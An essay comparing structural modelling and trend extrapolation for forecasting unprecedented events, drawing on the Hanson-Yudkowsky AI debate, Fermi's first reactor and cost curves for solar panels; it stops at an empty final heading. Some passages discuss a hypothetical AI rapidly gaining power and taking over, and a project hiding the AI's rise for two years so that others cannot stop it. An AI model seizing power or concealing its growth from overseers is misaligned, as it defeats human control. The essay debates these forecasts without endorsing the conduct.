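# Structural models versus trend extrapolation in forecasting unprecedented technological events

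## What the two sides disagree about

Some technological events have no precedent. Before December 1942, nobody had run a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, so nobody could count how often attempts at one succeed. A forecaster facing such an event can try to model the mechanism, working out what a process will do from its parts and the laws that govern them, or can instead extend a trend or look at how similar events turned out. Forecasters have long debated which approach deserves more trust. The best-known statement of this question comes from an argument about artificial intelligence (AI).

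In November 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, began debating in blog posts whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own abilities very quickly. The posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 18 November, in a post titled "Setting the Stage", Hanson listed seven points on which the two seemed to agree. Two of these were that mathematics and deep insights, "especially probability", can be powerful relative to trend fitting and crude analogies, and that long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, but not strongly so.

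Hanson relied on the study of economic growth, but he granted that a curve through past data is weak evidence and that good theory can beat it. He applied this to his own favourite historical pattern, a series of jumps in the rate of growth. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern did not continue, Hanson put the probability of that at between a quarter and a half.

The remaining disagreement was mostly about one scenario, in which a single hand-coded AI (one whose programmers write its design directly, rather than copying a human brain into software) changes without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1%. He thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%, though Yudkowsky did not supply that figure himself.

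Hanson thought he and Yudkowsky disagreed because they trusted different abstractions. His own came from growth economics, where many researchers had tested them on many cases, while Yudkowsky's were, in his view, largely home-made. Yudkowsky replied that the idea of an "intelligence explosion" was not his, since the mathematician I. J. Good had proposed it long before. He also doubted that the economists' testing counted for much here, because all their experience was of human beings. Each man thought the other was applying his theory beyond the range where there was reason to trust it.

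### The terms

*Forecasting with the Inside and Outside View*, a short introduction written for the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the trip to work to explain the inside and outside views. The same example can be extended to most of the other terms.

| Term | Meaning | On the way to work |
|---|---|---|
| Unprecedented event | An event of a kind that has never happened, so that nobody can count its frequency | The first run of a tram line that opens tomorrow |
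| Structural model | A model that derives the outcome from the parts of a process and the laws or causes that link them | Nine kilometres at 18 km/h plus a five-minute wait makes 35 minutes |
| Trend extrapolation | Fitting a curve to past values of a quantity and extending it, with no account of what produces it | The trip has grown by a minute a month since spring, so next month it will take a minute longer |
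| Reference class | The set of past cases a forecaster treats as similar to the one in question | All ordinary weekday mornings this year |
| Outside view | A forecast from how a reference class turned out, ignoring the details of the case | Late one morning in five, so a 20% chance of being late tomorrow |
| Inside view | A forecast from reasoning through the details of the case itself | Up at seven, out by half past, on the 7:40 bus, so on time |

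The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the inside and outside views, which can give very different forecasts. In an example from LessWrong's *Inside Outside View*, someone who can do a fifth of a project per day expects to finish in five days. But this person finished all their earlier projects just before the deadline, which is 30 days away this time, so the outside view predicts almost 30 days. The outside view does better in such cases because past results reflect causes of delay that nobody would think to list. If the question is whether someone will be late tomorrow, the record of past mornings already reflects missed buses and forgotten keys. This advantage shrinks if there is a blizzard tomorrow and there was none on those mornings.

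An unprecedented event has no track record, at least under its obvious description. A new tram line has never run, but a forecaster could count lines that have opened in other cities. Similarly, the first chain reaction was a new kind of event, but it was also a fairly ordinary example of an ambitious physics experiment. The forecast then depends on which description picks out the relevant cases. Yudkowsky did not object to counting in principle. He remarked that if he had seen how things went on a hundred planets in roughly our situation, he would be talking about that instead.

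People also use "outside view" for much more than reference classes, which causes confusion. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process behind an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. To explain the terms, he quoted a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who classed trend extrapolation as an *inside* view. By 2021, people were calling it an outside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) listed the things he had heard given that name, including trend extrapolation, deference to experts, and suspicion of anything that sounds like science fiction. He also made a list for "inside view", and one forecast of AI timelines appeared on both.

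Kokotajlo complained that reference classes have a good record in forecasting research and that the other practices get credit for it. One reader replied that the broad usage still marks a real distinction, since the outside methods rely on patterns and the inside ones on mechanisms. That description is fair, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because evidence that reference classes work is not evidence that extending a curve works, or vice versa. Extending a curve requires many measurements of one quantity, while a reference class requires many finished cases, and a forecaster may have plenty of measurements but no finished cases.

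### Probability for something that has never happened

A probability of 1% or 10% is easy to interpret when there are cases to count. On the frequency view, it is the proportion of cases in a reference class that turn out a certain way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* points out that this definition does not work for single events, since a coin tossed exactly once has a frequency of heads of either 0 or 1, however fair it is. The mathematician Richard von Mises held that the "probability of death" of a single person has no meaning, and by that standard neither do the probabilities Hanson and Yudkowsky exchanged.

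The alternative is to treat probability as a degree of belief, measured by a price. Someone's probability for an event is 10% if 10 pence is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays £1 if the event occurs. The event need not have happened before, but the person's prices must be consistent with each other. Someone who pays 10 pence for a ticket on a chain reaction and 95 pence for a ticket against one spends £1.05 and collects £1, whether or not the reaction occurs.

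Early in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi put a probability on a chain reaction in uranium, although he had no earlier chain reactions to count. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had conceived of the chain reaction in 1933, recalled the episode in reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*. Szilard wanted physicists to keep quiet about the possibility that uranium might sustain a chain reaction, and Fermi's response was "Nuts!" When Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi went to ask what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility. Rabi asked how remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds with pneumonia. Fermi's estimate was clear enough for Rabi to argue about what to do.

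Prices that fit together can still be silly, so something has to tie them to the world. The usual test is calibration: of all the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. The usual score comes from meteorology. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a rule that forecasters at the US Weather Bureau could not play by shading their true opinions. In the form now common for yes-or-no events, the Brier score is

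$$B=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-x_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave and $x_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on Monday and 30% on Tuesday, and it rains only on Monday. The two errors are $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ and $(0.3-0)^2=0.09$, and the score is their average, 0.065. Saying 50% every time earns 0.25. Shading doesn't pay, because someone who believes $p$ but announces $q$ expects a score of $p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2$, which is lowest at $q=p$.

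Brier counted the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so his figures are twice as large and run from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten actual forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who had said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 despite being perfectly calibrated. Calibration isn't enough, because a useful forecaster also has to tell wet days from dry ones. In a longer series of 85 forecasts, calibration was poor, and it rained on only half of the occasions when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more.

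Weather forecasts can be scored every day, but an unprecedented event may provide only one forecast to score. If Hanson gives a sudden AI takeover a 1% chance and Yudkowsky gives it 10%, their forecasts can be compared by Brier score, which runs from 0 to 1, with lower scores being better. If the takeover never comes, Hanson scores 0.0001 and Yudkowsky 0.01, which is hardly a difference. If it does come, they score 0.98 and 0.81, so both look bad, Yudkowsky somewhat less so. Waiting for the event is therefore a poor way to decide between their methods. A record of many forecasts about different new developments, grouped by method, could decide it.

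### Whether, how large and when

Such a record has to separate whether the event will happen, how large it will be, and when it will come, because a method can do well on one of these questions and badly on another.

*Timing Technology*, an essay by Gwern Branwen, quotes a 2013 interview with Eric Jackson, who had expected smartphones to take off in the middle of 2004. He was disappointed "over and over again" before adoption shot up. Jackson correctly predicted that smartphones would take off but got the date wrong, so his forecast would have been little help to anyone who had bet money on the date.

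Szilard's case is more extreme. By late 1938 he had spent five years, on and off, looking for an element that could sustain a chain reaction. On 21 December he gave up and wrote to the British Admiralty, asking it to withdraw his patent application because he couldn't make the process work. In early January he learned that the chemist Otto Hahn had found uranium splitting in two. Szilard saw at once that the fragments should give off neutrons, and on 26 January he cancelled his letter by telegram. He knew what to look for because he understood the mechanism, but he couldn't tell how soon it would be found.

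Yudkowsky expected his own kind of reasoning to have this weakness. He called it the "weak inside view", meaning causal reasoning that supports only loose, qualitative conclusions. He was prepared to say that technology would speed up if minds running a million times faster than ours took over engineering, but not by what factor. When the two met at a conference in Oxford before the debate, Hanson proposed checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted the observed curves of growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote that this had never occurred to him. By contrast, a forecaster can easily read a date off a fitted curve, but cannot use the curve to predict an event that involves a quantity nobody has plotted.

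Hanson and Yudkowsky also mixed up the three questions in their debate. Near the end, Hanson summarised the scenario as growth of more than twenty orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, in roughly a week. Yudkowsky said this didn't sound right. He imagined some years of work to reach a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had nanotechnology (machinery that builds things at the scale of molecules), and further growth after that. Part of the gap arose because Hanson was measuring something like total economic output. Still, they had argued for a month about the probability of an event without agreeing on its size.

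Yudkowsky said his argument would still hold if the AI's rise took two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years. The speed of the rise affects whether a takeover happens at all, since others may be able to stop a slow one.

In principle, these disagreements could be tested against the historical record, as Yudkowsky himself suggested. He wondered how the two approaches had fared in past disputes where one side extended a surface pattern across a change in its causes and the other reasoned about the causes. He wrote that it was "kinda hard to think of what that historical case would be", but that perhaps he just didn't know enough history.

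The chain reaction is a weaker candidate than it looks, because Szilard's account gives Fermi's ten per cent estimate without his reasons. The episode shows an eminent physicist giving low odds to something that turned out to be possible, but it doesn't show which method, if any, misled him. In *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares ask what physical argument could have supported the estimate. Some of Fermi's defenders guess that he had noticed the Earth had never blown up in a cascade of radioactivity, which would be an inference from past cases. Yudkowsky and Soares have a good reply, that engineers can arrange atoms in ways nature has not.

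## The case for modelling the mechanism

In "The Weak Inside View", a post in his collection with Hanson, Yudkowsky recommended causal reasoning for only some forecasts. He sorted problems by how well people understand their causes and whether those causes stay the same.

He thought a forecaster should simply calculate the outcome when every part of a process behaves predictably. Engineers can plot the path of the first moon rocket before launch and check a computer chip before it is made. The rocket is new, but it obeys laws already tested on many other things. He preferred the outside view for problems that have much the same causes as many earlier ones and that people tend to be too optimistic about.

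The weak inside view is for events whose causes have changed, when nobody understands the new causes precisely enough to calculate the outcome. Past cases are a poor guide to such events, and Yudkowsky expected people who relied on them to end up arguing about which cases were similar. A forecaster can still reason loosely about the causes, but Yudkowsky trusted the result only where one conclusion had much more support than the alternatives.

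### Extrapolating past a change in the causes

To use this scheme, a forecaster has to notice when the causes have changed. Yudkowsky grew suspicious when someone carried "a level N feature across a shift in level N − 1 causes", where level N is the observed pattern and level N − 1 is whatever produces it.

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips by human engineers. In 2008 he would not have bet against someone who extended the curve to 2015, since the same sort of engineers would still be doing the work. But he objected to extending it past the arrival of machines that think far better than people, as he thought the futurist Ray Kurzweil did in graphs that run well beyond the point where $1,000 buys a billion times the power of a human brain. By then machines would be designing the chips. All the data behind the curve come from a period when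 engineers' neurons ran at one speed, so the data can't show what happens when engineers think a million times faster. Yudkowsky himself expected faster progress, but he didn't assume it would be exponential, since computing power might shoot up to the limits of physics and stop there.

By this test, a curve can be a good guide up to one date and a bad one afterwards. That seems right, but someone who only fits curves can't apply the test. They would have to know what produces Moore's law before they could say that machine engineers would disturb it, and that knowledge is already a small structural model. The test also misses some failures. Yudkowsky himself pointed out that house prices rose for a long time and then fell, without any tremendous change in how the housing market worked.

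He had once extrapolated Moore's law himself to predict when computers would match the brain's hardware. He gave this up after concluding that the amount of hardware an AI needs depends on how clever its designers are, so someone could predict future chips perfectly and still get the date wrong.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky's best example of a mechanism that matters is Fermi's reactor, which he described in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. In late 1942, Fermi's team built what they called a pile, a stack of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in alternate layers, in a squash court under the stands of a University of Chicago stadium.

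When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, $k$, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another fission. The rest escape through the surface, or other atoms absorb them. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so $k$ rises as the pile grows.

A few uranium atoms are always splitting of their own accord, which gives the pile a steady supply of fresh neutrons. Suppose this supply is $S$ neutrons per generation, where a generation is the time from one round of fissions to the next. The neutrons from one generation ago have now become $kS$, those from two generations ago have become $k^2S$, and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total settles at

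$$N=S(1+k+k^2+k^3+\dots)=\frac{S}{1-k}$$

At $k=0.9$ the pile holds 10 times the fresh supply, at 0.99 it holds 100 times, and at 0.999 it holds 1,000 times. The level climbs more and more steeply as $k$ approaches 1, but it always settles while $k$ is below 1. Above 1, each term in the sum is larger than the one before, and the total has no limit. At $k=0.9994$ the level settles at about 1,700 times the fresh supply, while at $k=1.0006$, only 0.12% higher, it keeps growing until something stops it.

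Yudkowsky argued that someone who knew only how the earlier layers of Fermi's nuclear pile had behaved could easily have assumed that layer 57 would be much like layer 56. If Fermi had reasoned this way, Yudkowsky suggested, he would have endangered students at the University of Chicago.

On 2 December the pile had 57 layers, and strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, were holding $k$ below 1. Corbin Allardice and Edward Trapnell's account in the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), based on interviews with more than a dozen of the people present, describes what happened as the physicist George Weil pulled out the last control rod in stages. Early on, Fermi pointed to where the pen would level off on the chart, and it stopped there. He correctly predicted every later movement of the instruments. In mid-afternoon he had Weil pull the rod out another foot and told the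 man beside him that this time the line would keep climbing, which it did.

With all the absorbers out, $k$ was about 1.0006. Yudkowsky wrote that the neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold ($2^{14}$). These figures are rough. In his own report, *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952), Fermi gave a doubling time of about one minute with the cadmium fully out. Herbert Anderson, who helped to build the pile, later corrected the starting time from 3:25 to 3:36, which leaves 17 minutes before Fermi shut the pile down at 3:53. With a two-minute doubling time, the rise would then have been about 360-fold. On any of these figures, the neutron level kept doubling, which had not happened in any smaller pile.

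### Why it took minutes

A neutron level that doubles every minute or two gives people time to react. Fermi had this time because a small share of the neutrons come from the fission fragments, which can take seconds or longer to release them. The rest appear at the moment of fission.

HyperPhysics' *Control Rods for Fission Reactors* has a simple way to estimate the effect. It assumes that a generation lasts a thousandth of a second and that 0.65% of neutrons arrive 14 seconds late on average. At $k=1.0006$ the level needs $\ln 2/\ln 1.0006$, or about 1,155 generations, to double. If all the neutrons came out at once, this would take

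$$1155\times 0.001\ \text{s}\approx 1.2\ \text{s}$$

With the late neutrons included, the average generation is much longer, and doubling takes

$$1155\times(0.9935\times 0.001+0.0065\times 14)\ \text{s}\approx 106\ \text{s}$$

The second figure is close to what happened. Without delayed neutrons, the pile would have gone through Yudkowsky's 14 doublings in about 16 seconds.

The physicists knew about the delayed neutrons before anyone started a chain reaction, so they could work out in advance whether it would be controllable. The US government's official account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, quotes a May 1942 report by Snell, Nedzel and Ibser, who bombarded 106 pounds of uranium oxide with neutrons, switched off the beam and counted the neutrons that kept coming. They found that about 1% of fission neutrons are delayed by at least a hundredth of a second.

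Delayed neutrons slow the chain reaction only while it needs them to sustain itself. Once $k$ passes about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. The level then doubles in a small fraction of a second and the reaction becomes explosive, as physicists at Los Alamos explained in *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*. A gently running pile gives little outward sign of this second threshold. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, uses the narrow margin between the two thresholds as part of its argument. Fermi stopped at 1.0006 because he understood that the reaction would become explosive at a slightly higher $k$.

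### How Fermi knew it would be layer 56

Yudkowsky wrote that Fermi "calculates" that the pile will reach $k=1$ between layers 56 and 57. According to Fermi's report, he got this number only partly from theory, although "calculates" suggests that he derived it entirely that way.

Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago project, recalled Fermi deriving the equation for the critical size of a sphere at the blackboard, according to Argonne National Laboratory. Using the equation requires a value of $k$ for an endless expanse of the material, with no surface through which neutrons can escape. To get this value, the team built thirty small piles that could not sustain a reaction before they built the real one. An assembly in May 1942 multiplied neutrons well enough that the physicist Samuel Allison remembered being sure a larger one would work, in an interview kept by the Nuclear Museum. From then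 on, he said, they were mainly waiting for industry to make tons of material that they had only in pounds.

The small piles gave values of $k$ of 1.07 for uranium metal and about 1.03 to 1.04 for uranium oxide, depending on the graphite. These turned out to be too low by 0.003 or 0.004. The error matters because the critical size depends on how far $k$ exceeds 1, and the average excess was only about 0.054. Fermi's figures imply that a calculation from the small piles would have given an effective radius of about 367 cm. The pile he built was just past critical with an effective radius of 355 cm, so the calculation would have overestimated the radius by 3% and the volume by about 10%.

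A 3% error is impressive for a machine that nobody had built before, but it is too large to determine the layer at which to stop building. The designers had also allowed a generous margin, and according to the Smyth Report, the pile reached critical size at only three quarters of the height in the most cautious estimates. The physicists took measurements as they built, because a team that relied on those estimates alone would have passed the critical point without noticing.

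Each night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile. Neutrons make indium radioactive, and the next morning they measured the foil's radioactivity, $A$. This count should become infinite as $k$ reaches 1, but it's hard to tell from a rising curve where that will happen. Fermi therefore plotted $R^2/A$, where $R$ is the effective radius of the unfinished pile. If the material were only just good enough to reach $k=1$ at infinite size, $A$ would grow in proportion to $R^2$ and the ratio would stay constant. In better material, $A$ grows faster and the ratio has to reach zero at the critical size.

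The table gives some of Fermi's measurements. Each entry in the last column shows where a straight line through that row and the one above it would reach zero.

| Layers built | Count per minute, $A$ | $R^2/A$ | Layer at which the line reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 47.5 |
| 33 | 345 | 178 | 48.5 |
| 41 | 850 | 98 | 50.8 |
| 47 | 1,940 | 52 | 53.8 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54.7 |
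| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 55.8 |

Fermi extrapolated a trend and wrote that the values "converge to zero at about the 56th layer". The team stopped at layer 57. The early straight-line extrapolations missed by eight or nine layers, but they erred on the safe side and improved as the pile grew.

Yet a forecaster who extrapolated the raw count would have missed the event. Between layers 19 and 45, $A$ grew exponentially at a steady 10% to 13% per layer. If this growth had continued, the count at layer 57 would have been about 5,100 per minute, which is unremarkable. In fact the count had already passed 12,000 at layer 54, and at layer 57 it had no settled value. Both extrapolations use measurements from the same foil in the same pile, but Fermi chose the right one because he knew from his theory which quantity had to reach zero and why that mattered.

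Both sides of the debate can therefore use this case. Supporters of trend extrapolation can point out that a fitted curve located the critical layer better than a calculation from the small piles, and supporters of modelling the mechanism can reply that nobody would have drawn that curve without the theory. For an unprecedented event, the reply seems to me stronger in only one respect, which is that a better curve can't supply the idea of a threshold, although it can correct a theory's numbers.

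Fermi had exact laws, measured constants and data from 54 layers of the pile, so his forecast belongs with the moon rocket rather than with examples of the weak inside view. The years before the pile offer better examples of loose causal reasoning.

### Looser arguments, 1933 to 1940

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine". *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, in Invention & Technology, explains that he thought the nucleus might hold a great deal of energy, but that people could get at it only in small amounts, through radioactivity. This fairly described every nuclear reaction anyone had seen. The same year, Szilard thought of the chain reaction. If some element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would sustain itself, and the yields of earlier experiments would be no guide to how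 much energy it could release. In Yudkowsky's terms, Rutherford had extended a pattern to a case where its causes had changed.

In 1933, Szilard found a gap in Rutherford's argument but did not prove him wrong. He showed only that a nuclear chain reaction could happen if a suitable element existed, and he knew of none until Hahn's discovery of fission.

When Fermi told Rabi in early 1939 that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, which he put at ten per cent, physicists knew that uranium split but hadn't yet measured how many neutrons came out. That April, two groups at Columbia University, one with Szilard and one with Fermi, published measurements showing that a chain reaction might be possible. When Fermi's group began measuring $k$ in July 1941, they still didn't know whether it could ever exceed 1, because impurities in the uranium and graphite absorbed neutrons. By 1942, Fermi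 could predict where the pen recording the reactor's neutron intensity would stop. He had known the basic mechanism since 1939, and most of what he learned in between came from measurement.

The bomb was a harder problem because a mass of uranium below the critical size doesn't explode at all, so its designers had no smaller atomic explosions to extrapolate from. The Smyth Report gives this as one reason why theoretical physics mattered so much at Los Alamos.

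Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, faced this problem in March 1940 when they estimated how much pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would sustain an explosive chain reaction. Earlier estimates for ordinary uranium had run to tons, far too much for a practical weapon. They calculated about 600 grams. By early 1943, physicists with better measurements put the figure for a bare sphere at 60 kilograms, a hundred times as much, although a shell that reflected neutrons back into the uranium could cut this to around 20 kilograms.

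Frisch and Peierls underestimated the critical mass because they overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, which nobody had measured. Their critical radius was too small by a factor of about four, and mass grows with the cube of the radius, so the error in the mass was much larger. But their conclusion that an aircraft could carry such a bomb holds whether the critical mass is 600 grams, 20 kilograms or 60 kilograms. It would have failed only if the true figure had been many times larger than these.

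This is probably the best case for the weak inside view. A forecaster can get a number badly wrong and still answer the question correctly, provided the question leaves enough room for error. The memorandum was a much worse guide to how hard the bomb would be to make, since the bomb would need a hundred times more separated uranium-235 than it estimated. Yudkowsky's claim that much faster minds would speed up technology is meant to work in the same way. He doesn't need to know the factor, so long as everything that might slow progress down is small compared with a millionfold increase in the speed of thought. That depends on experiments, factories and other things that don't run at the speed of thought, and he has to address them before the support counts as lopsided.

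### Remembered successes

In all of these stories, the people who reasoned about mechanisms turned out to be right, so this handful of famous cases can show how causal reasoning succeeds but not how often. People retell the story of Szilard because he was right. A physicist who had an equally clever idea in 1933 about a reaction that turned out not to exist would be much harder to find in the history books. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that Fermi could have been wrong, and cites Castle Bravo, a later hydrogen bomb test that gave three times the expected yield because its designers had misjudged one ingredient.

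Readers can also disagree about who resembles Fermi. In a comment on Yudkowsky's 2008 post, a reader named Tyrrell compared Hanson to Fermi because Hanson had an established body of theory and a definite forecast. Tyrrell compared Yudkowsky to a bystander warning Fermi that something unforeseen might happen at layer 32, and wrote that if Yudkowsky thought the forecast was wrong, he should say where the error was.

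Another commenter, Chris Hibbert, thought neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky matched Fermi, who had described a precise mechanism, stated his predictions in advance and confirmed them by experiment. Hanson was drawing a rough line through a few historical events, and many different outcomes would fit it. Yudkowsky was proposing a change of regime like Fermi's, but had produced no mathematical or detailed physical model to quantify it. Hibbert concluded that the story of the pile made a sudden takeoff plausible at some point, which Hanson had already granted, but did not show that it was likely.

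Hanson accepted that growth economics was far less precise than nuclear physics. He claimed only that its models were at least as well thought out, and as "disciplined in contact with reality", as Yudkowsky's theories. Hibbert agreed with him.

Hibbert's objection is a good one, and Yudkowsky had conceded part of it in his post. A chain reaction repeats one step, so it has a single $k$ that physicists can measure. A self-improving AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find a new one each time. Yudkowsky suggested using the AI's average multiplication factor instead, but he had no way to calculate it. Seventeen years later, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* says that nobody can yet model AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood his pile.

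The same supplement contains an imaginary dialogue in which one speaker argues that people who can't locate a dangerous threshold should stop adding bricks. That may be good advice about caution, but someone could accept it and still give the threshold a low probability. In 2008 Yudkowsky lacked the two things a theorist would need to forecast a takeoff as Fermi forecast criticality: a quantity that must reach a known value when self-improvement becomes self-sustaining, and a series of measurements showing it approaching that value.

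## The case for extending the trend

A forecaster who can't model a process may still have decades of measurements of what it produces. The price of a solar panel depends on silicon, factory size, trade policy and thousands of small engineering improvements, and nobody has a theory that predicts all of these. Yet between 1980 and 2013 the price fell by about 10% a year. Supporters of trend extrapolation argue that the price curve already reflects the combined effects of all these causes, including those nobody would think to model. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, accept that each technology has its own reasons for its cost rising or falling in a given year. They forecast costs without using those reasons, and could still estimate how large their errors would be.

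A curve is also easy to test. Anyone can fit one to the data up to 1990 and see how well it predicts what came next, a test forecasters call a hindcast. A fair hindcast is harder to do with a detailed causal model, because the builder knows what happened after 1990 and may have chosen the model's parts with that in mind.

Finally, extending a trend leaves forecasters less room for wishful thinking than expert judgment does. Farmer and Lafond point out that for several decades experts' forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three.

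### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. In its general form, Moore's law holds that the cost of a technology changes by a fixed percentage each year:

$$p_t=p_0e^{\mu t}$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting cost and $\mu$ is the yearly rate of change. For solar panels $\mu$ is about −0.10, so each year's cost is about 90% ($e^{-0.10}$) of the last. The same formula applies to transistors, whose cost fell by about 39% a year in Farmer and Lafond's data, and to milk, whose cost fell by about 2% a year.

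Under Moore's law, progress depends only on the calendar. The aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright had proposed in 1936 that it depends on production, because aircraft became cheaper as manufacturers built more of them. Wright's law holds that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the total number ever made, doubles:

$$c=ax^{-b}$$

Here $a$ is the cost of the first unit, $x$ is cumulative production, and each doubling of $x$ multiplies the unit cost by $2^{-b}$. The usual explanation is that people learn by doing, but a forecaster can fit the curve without knowing whether that is correct.

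Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years. Wright's law then predicts that the cost will fall by about 10.6% a year, and fitting Moore's law to the same data gives the same rate. The forecasts differ if production takes longer to double. If the next doubling takes ten years, Wright's law predicts a fall of 2.2% a year over that decade, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

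Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to compare six formulas on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined the two laws fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors when forecasting, because there were only 10 to 39 years of data for each technology and the extra parameter let the formula fit noise. They dropped it from the final comparison.

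Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, calculated that Wright's law and Moore's law have the same expected error when production grows steadily. Telling the laws apart would require technologies whose production grows unevenly, and the paper's data include few of these.

The choice of law matters more as a technology matures. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, estimate that solar and wind would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at their present rates, so growth has to slow before then. The paper's forecast for the cost of solar electricity in 2050 is about \$8 per megawatt-hour using Moore's law, and \$12 to \$15 using Wright's law with plausible growth in production.

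*The structure of technological learning* (2026) applies Wright's law to equipment that splits water to make hydrogen. A forecaster using the law has to decide whether experience with one design, or in one country, also makes the others cheaper. Different defensible choices lead to materially different costs, even with the same percentage fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production. Forecasters who fit curves therefore have some room to adjust the result, though less than those who build detailed models.

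### How large the errors should be

Farmer and Lafond's main contribution is a formula for how far off a forecast is likely to be. They treat the logarithm of the cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t=y_{t-1}+\mu+n_t$$

In the random walk model, the log cost changes each year by the usual amount, $\mu$, plus a random shock, $n_t$, whose standard deviation is $K$. The shocks are permanent, so if a silicon shortage makes panels 15% more expensive this year, the forecast for every later year starts from the higher price. Fitting a straight line to all the data means assuming instead that the price will return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave better forecasts on average, especially a few years ahead.

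To make a forecast, they average the last $m$ yearly changes to estimate $\mu$, and then add that amount for each of the next $\tau$ years. The error has variance

$$K^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the $\tau$ future shocks, which are independent and each have variance $K^2$, so their total variance is $\tau K^2$. The second term comes from error in the estimated slope. The slope is an average of $m$ noisy changes, so its variance is $K^2/m$. Extending it for $\tau$ years multiplies the error by $\tau$ and the variance by $\tau^2$.

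For example, take $K=0.15$, which is about right for solar panels, with 15 past changes and a forecast ten years ahead:

$$0.15^2\left(10+\frac{10^2}{15}\right)\approx 0.375$$

The standard deviation is the square root of this, about 0.61. Since $y$ is a logarithm, one standard deviation is a factor of $e^{0.61}$, or about 1.8. If the forecast is 30 cents, the price should end up between 16 and 55 cents about two times in three.

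In this example, future shocks make up 60% of the variance and uncertainty about the slope makes up 40%. The two are equal when $\tau=m$, and the slope matters more for longer forecasts. In a 30-year forecast based on 15 years of data, most of the variance comes from uncertainty about the slope.

The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows $K$, but in practice they have to estimate it from the same few years of data. Measured relative to that estimate, the expected squared error is a sixth larger than the formula gives when there are 15 past changes, and twice as large when there are five.

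Farmer and Lafond tested this on 66 technologies, narrowed to the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including DNA sequencing and Japanese beer. For each one, they started from past years and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead, using only the five most recent changes at that point. Across the resulting 6,391 forecasts, errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice the predicted size, even after allowing for the estimated $K$.

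The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks cancel out less often than independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter for this and chose a single value for all 53 technologies to match the errors. The revised formula agreed well with the hindcasts. In the example above, it widens the factor from 1.8 to about 2.3.

Fitting one number to thousands of errors gives the hindcasts little unfair advantage. The selection of technologies is a bigger concern, because it used each technology's whole record to check whether its cost had fallen, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The 13 excluded technologies include nuclear electricity, which became more expensive, and crude oil, which had no clear trend. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) write in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* that the vast majority of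 technologies have had roughly constant costs. The hindcasts therefore show how far a cost that is already falling can stray from its trend, but not whether a new technology's cost will start to fall.

To estimate how fast a new technology's costs will fall, a forecaster needs some knowledge of the technology itself. In *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*, Sievert and colleagues asked experts to rate how complex a technology's components were and how much customisation they needed, then used the ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. When they checked this method against the histories of solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, their ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

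### The forecast for solar panels

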